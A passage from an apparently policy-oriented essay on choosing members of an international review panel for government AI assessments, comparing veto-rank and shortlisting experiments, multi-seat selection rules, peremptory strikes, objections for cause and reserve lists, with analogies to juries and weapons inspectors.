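De Clippel and colleagues tested veto-rank on 70 students at New York University and shortlisting on another 88. Each student played 40 rounds, with a new randomly chosen partner each time. The five options were worth between nothing and $1 to each player, in steps of 25 cents. Students knew their own and their partners' preferences, which changed every ten rounds.

In the table, an outcome is bad if another option was better for both players, or if either player got one of their two least valuable options.

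| Preferences of the two players | Honest players, veto-rank | Bad outcomes, veto-rank | Bad outcomes, shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely opposed | 50% | 27% | 18% |
| Opposed only on the top two, as with X and Y | 43% | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed favourites, same second choice | 31% | 12% | 11% |
| Mixed | 26% | 21% | 10% |

At most half of the students were honest under veto-rank. Shortlisting led to fewer bad outcomes with every set of preferences, though the difference was not statistically significant where the players shared a second choice. With practice, bad outcomes under veto-rank became rarer when preferences were completely opposed, but slightly more common with the other three sets of preferences.

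Shortlisting worked less well when both players had the same second choice, because some students resented a greedy offer. The first player could leave out this obvious compromise and offer their own favourite with two options that both players disliked. Some partners then picked one of the bad options, losing money to punish the first player. Many first players seem to have expected this, since 42 per cent included the compromise. Governments might well be more spiteful than the students, who had a different partner in the next round.

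Shortlisting raised the two players' combined earnings by only three to five cents a round, from totals between $1.26 and $1.67. These figures exclude the case of completely opposed preferences, in which the players' total never varied much.

De Clippel and colleagues also examined New Jersey records of real disputes from 1985 to 1996. They found 249 occasions on which an employer had ranked the same two arbitrators twice, with neither selected in between. In about a third of these, the employer reversed its ranking. This suggests that some employers ranked strategically, though an employer could also have changed its mind or wanted different skills for a different dispute.

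Rival governments would know less about each other's preferences than the students did, which would make tricks riskier but mistakes more likely. They would also care about much more than one reviewer. The experiment is a good reason to avoid simultaneous strikes and rankings when two states choose one person, but it is weak evidence about how a larger panel would work.

### When many states choose many reviewers

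Two rivals can also use shortlisting to fill several seats. *Adversarial Selection* (Cohen, Klement and colleagues, 2026) proposes that one party divide the candidates into as many groups as there are seats, and that the other pick one person from each group. Suppose there are three seats and nine candidates, numbered from 1, the first state's favourite, to 9, the second's. The groups must contain two, three and three people, so one candidate is left out.

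The first state expects the second to pick the highest number in each group, so it forms the groups 1–2, 3–5 and 6–8. The second state then picks 2, 5 and 8. The result is the same if the second state forms the groups and the first picks. The three people chosen are spread evenly across the range of opinion, and Cohen and colleagues prove that no other procedure gives a more representative selection. But their main result assumes just two parties with opposite preferences.

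If 30 governments had two strikes each, they could remove 60 candidates, so a panel of 15 would need a list of 75 names to be sure of filling its seats. There may not be 75 qualified people who are willing to serve. With so many governments, each would also have more reason to save its strikes and hope that another would remove an unpopular candidate. If they all did this, the candidate would not be removed.

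Requiring several strikes to remove one person would help. If it took three, the 60 strikes could remove at most 20 people, and a list of 35 would be enough. Economists and computer scientists have studied more refined versions of this idea. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes a "simultaneous veto" in which each candidate starts with a certain amount of support, every voter steadily reduces the support of the remaining candidate they like least, and candidates are eliminated when their support reaches zero. A known flaw of this method is that a candidate can tie for first place even if every voter ranks them below the same other candidate.

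The order of vetoes also matters. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) examines how to turn vetoes into a ranking of candidates that respects the objections of groups of voters in proportion to their size. Simultaneous vetoes and vetoes in a fixed rotation meet one version of this standard, but vetoes in an arbitrary order may not. States should therefore veto candidates simultaneously or in a rotation fixed beforehand, rather than let the secretariat choose who goes next each time.

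When strikes are shared, a small country with good reason to fear a particular reviewer may find no allies to join its objection. A veto limited to reviews of its own assessment, as with inspectors, would protect it better.

### Strikes, stated causes and reserves

A combined rule would let each government reject a few candidates without giving reasons, require a stated cause for any further objection, and provide a reserve list to fill any gaps. American courts choose juries in a similar way. Cohen and colleagues describe how each side may dismiss a limited number of potential jurors without explanation and may ask the judge to exclude others for cause. Other people summoned that day replace those dismissed.

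When a government strikes a member of a review panel, that member should be excluded only from reviews of that government's own assessment. If the panel has 15 members and each government may strike two, the other 13 remain available for that review, and nobody loses a seat on the panel. Allowing strikes without reasons is useful because a government may suspect a reviewer of working for a rival's intelligence service but be unable to reveal why. It also lets the government avoid accusing anyone in public.

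If the panel has only two specialists in computer networks, a government with two strikes could still remove both before a review of its cyber tests, much as Iran removed experts in enrichment. The rules should therefore allow only one strike per specialism.

Evidence from juries suggests that striking candidates would also remove people with strong views. One study cited by Cohen and colleagues found that American prosecutors disproportionately dismissed younger people and defence lawyers disproportionately dismissed older ones, which left more middle-aged jurors. A review panel might similarly end up with fewer outspoken critics of any government. This could make its verdict easier to accept, but those critics may be the people most likely to find a fault.

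The rules need to define what counts as cause for an objection and say who decides. Acceptable causes could include a financial interest in a model under review, a job that depends on a rival government, an undisclosed tie, or an earlier breach of confidentiality. Nationality alone should not count, or a government could exclude a whole country's experts, as Iran did. The panel should deal with complaints about the balance of the list, like Russia's in 2021, when choosing the list, because they are not a cause for rejecting any one person.

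Three panel members drawn by lot, none from the countries concerned, could rule on an objection within 30 days. Neither the objecting government nor the official who chose the candidate should be the judge. In the Fordow case, the three members would have had to decide whether taking the pages to Vienna was serious enough to disqualify two inspectors. Iran might have lost, but it could still have used its strikes to exclude them.

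The panel should also require governments to raise any objections before it names the team for a particular review, as the OPCW does. Otherwise a government could challenge one reviewer after another while the assessment went out of date.

Reserve candidates should go through the same objection process as the main list, in advance, so that a replacement can start at once. If vetoes were independent and each candidate had a 3 per cent risk of one, three reserves would be enough to fill every gap more than 99.9 per cent of the time on a panel of 15, and about 97 per cent of the time on a panel of 40. These figures are too optimistic because objections cluster and some skills are scarce. A spare chemist cannot replace a network specialist, and all three reserves might come from a country whose candidates a government has decided to reject.

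One reserve for each of the seven specialisms would be safer. With two members per specialism, the panel would then need 21 people, most of the 28 available in the earlier invented example. If there are too few experts for this, sitting members should stay until their replacements arrive.

A government whose objections are overruled could still refuse to hand over its test questions. OPCW inspectors may record in their report that a state refused to let them interview someone, and any explanation it gave. A review panel could likewise report which reviewers it offered, what the government withheld from them, and any explanation the government gave.
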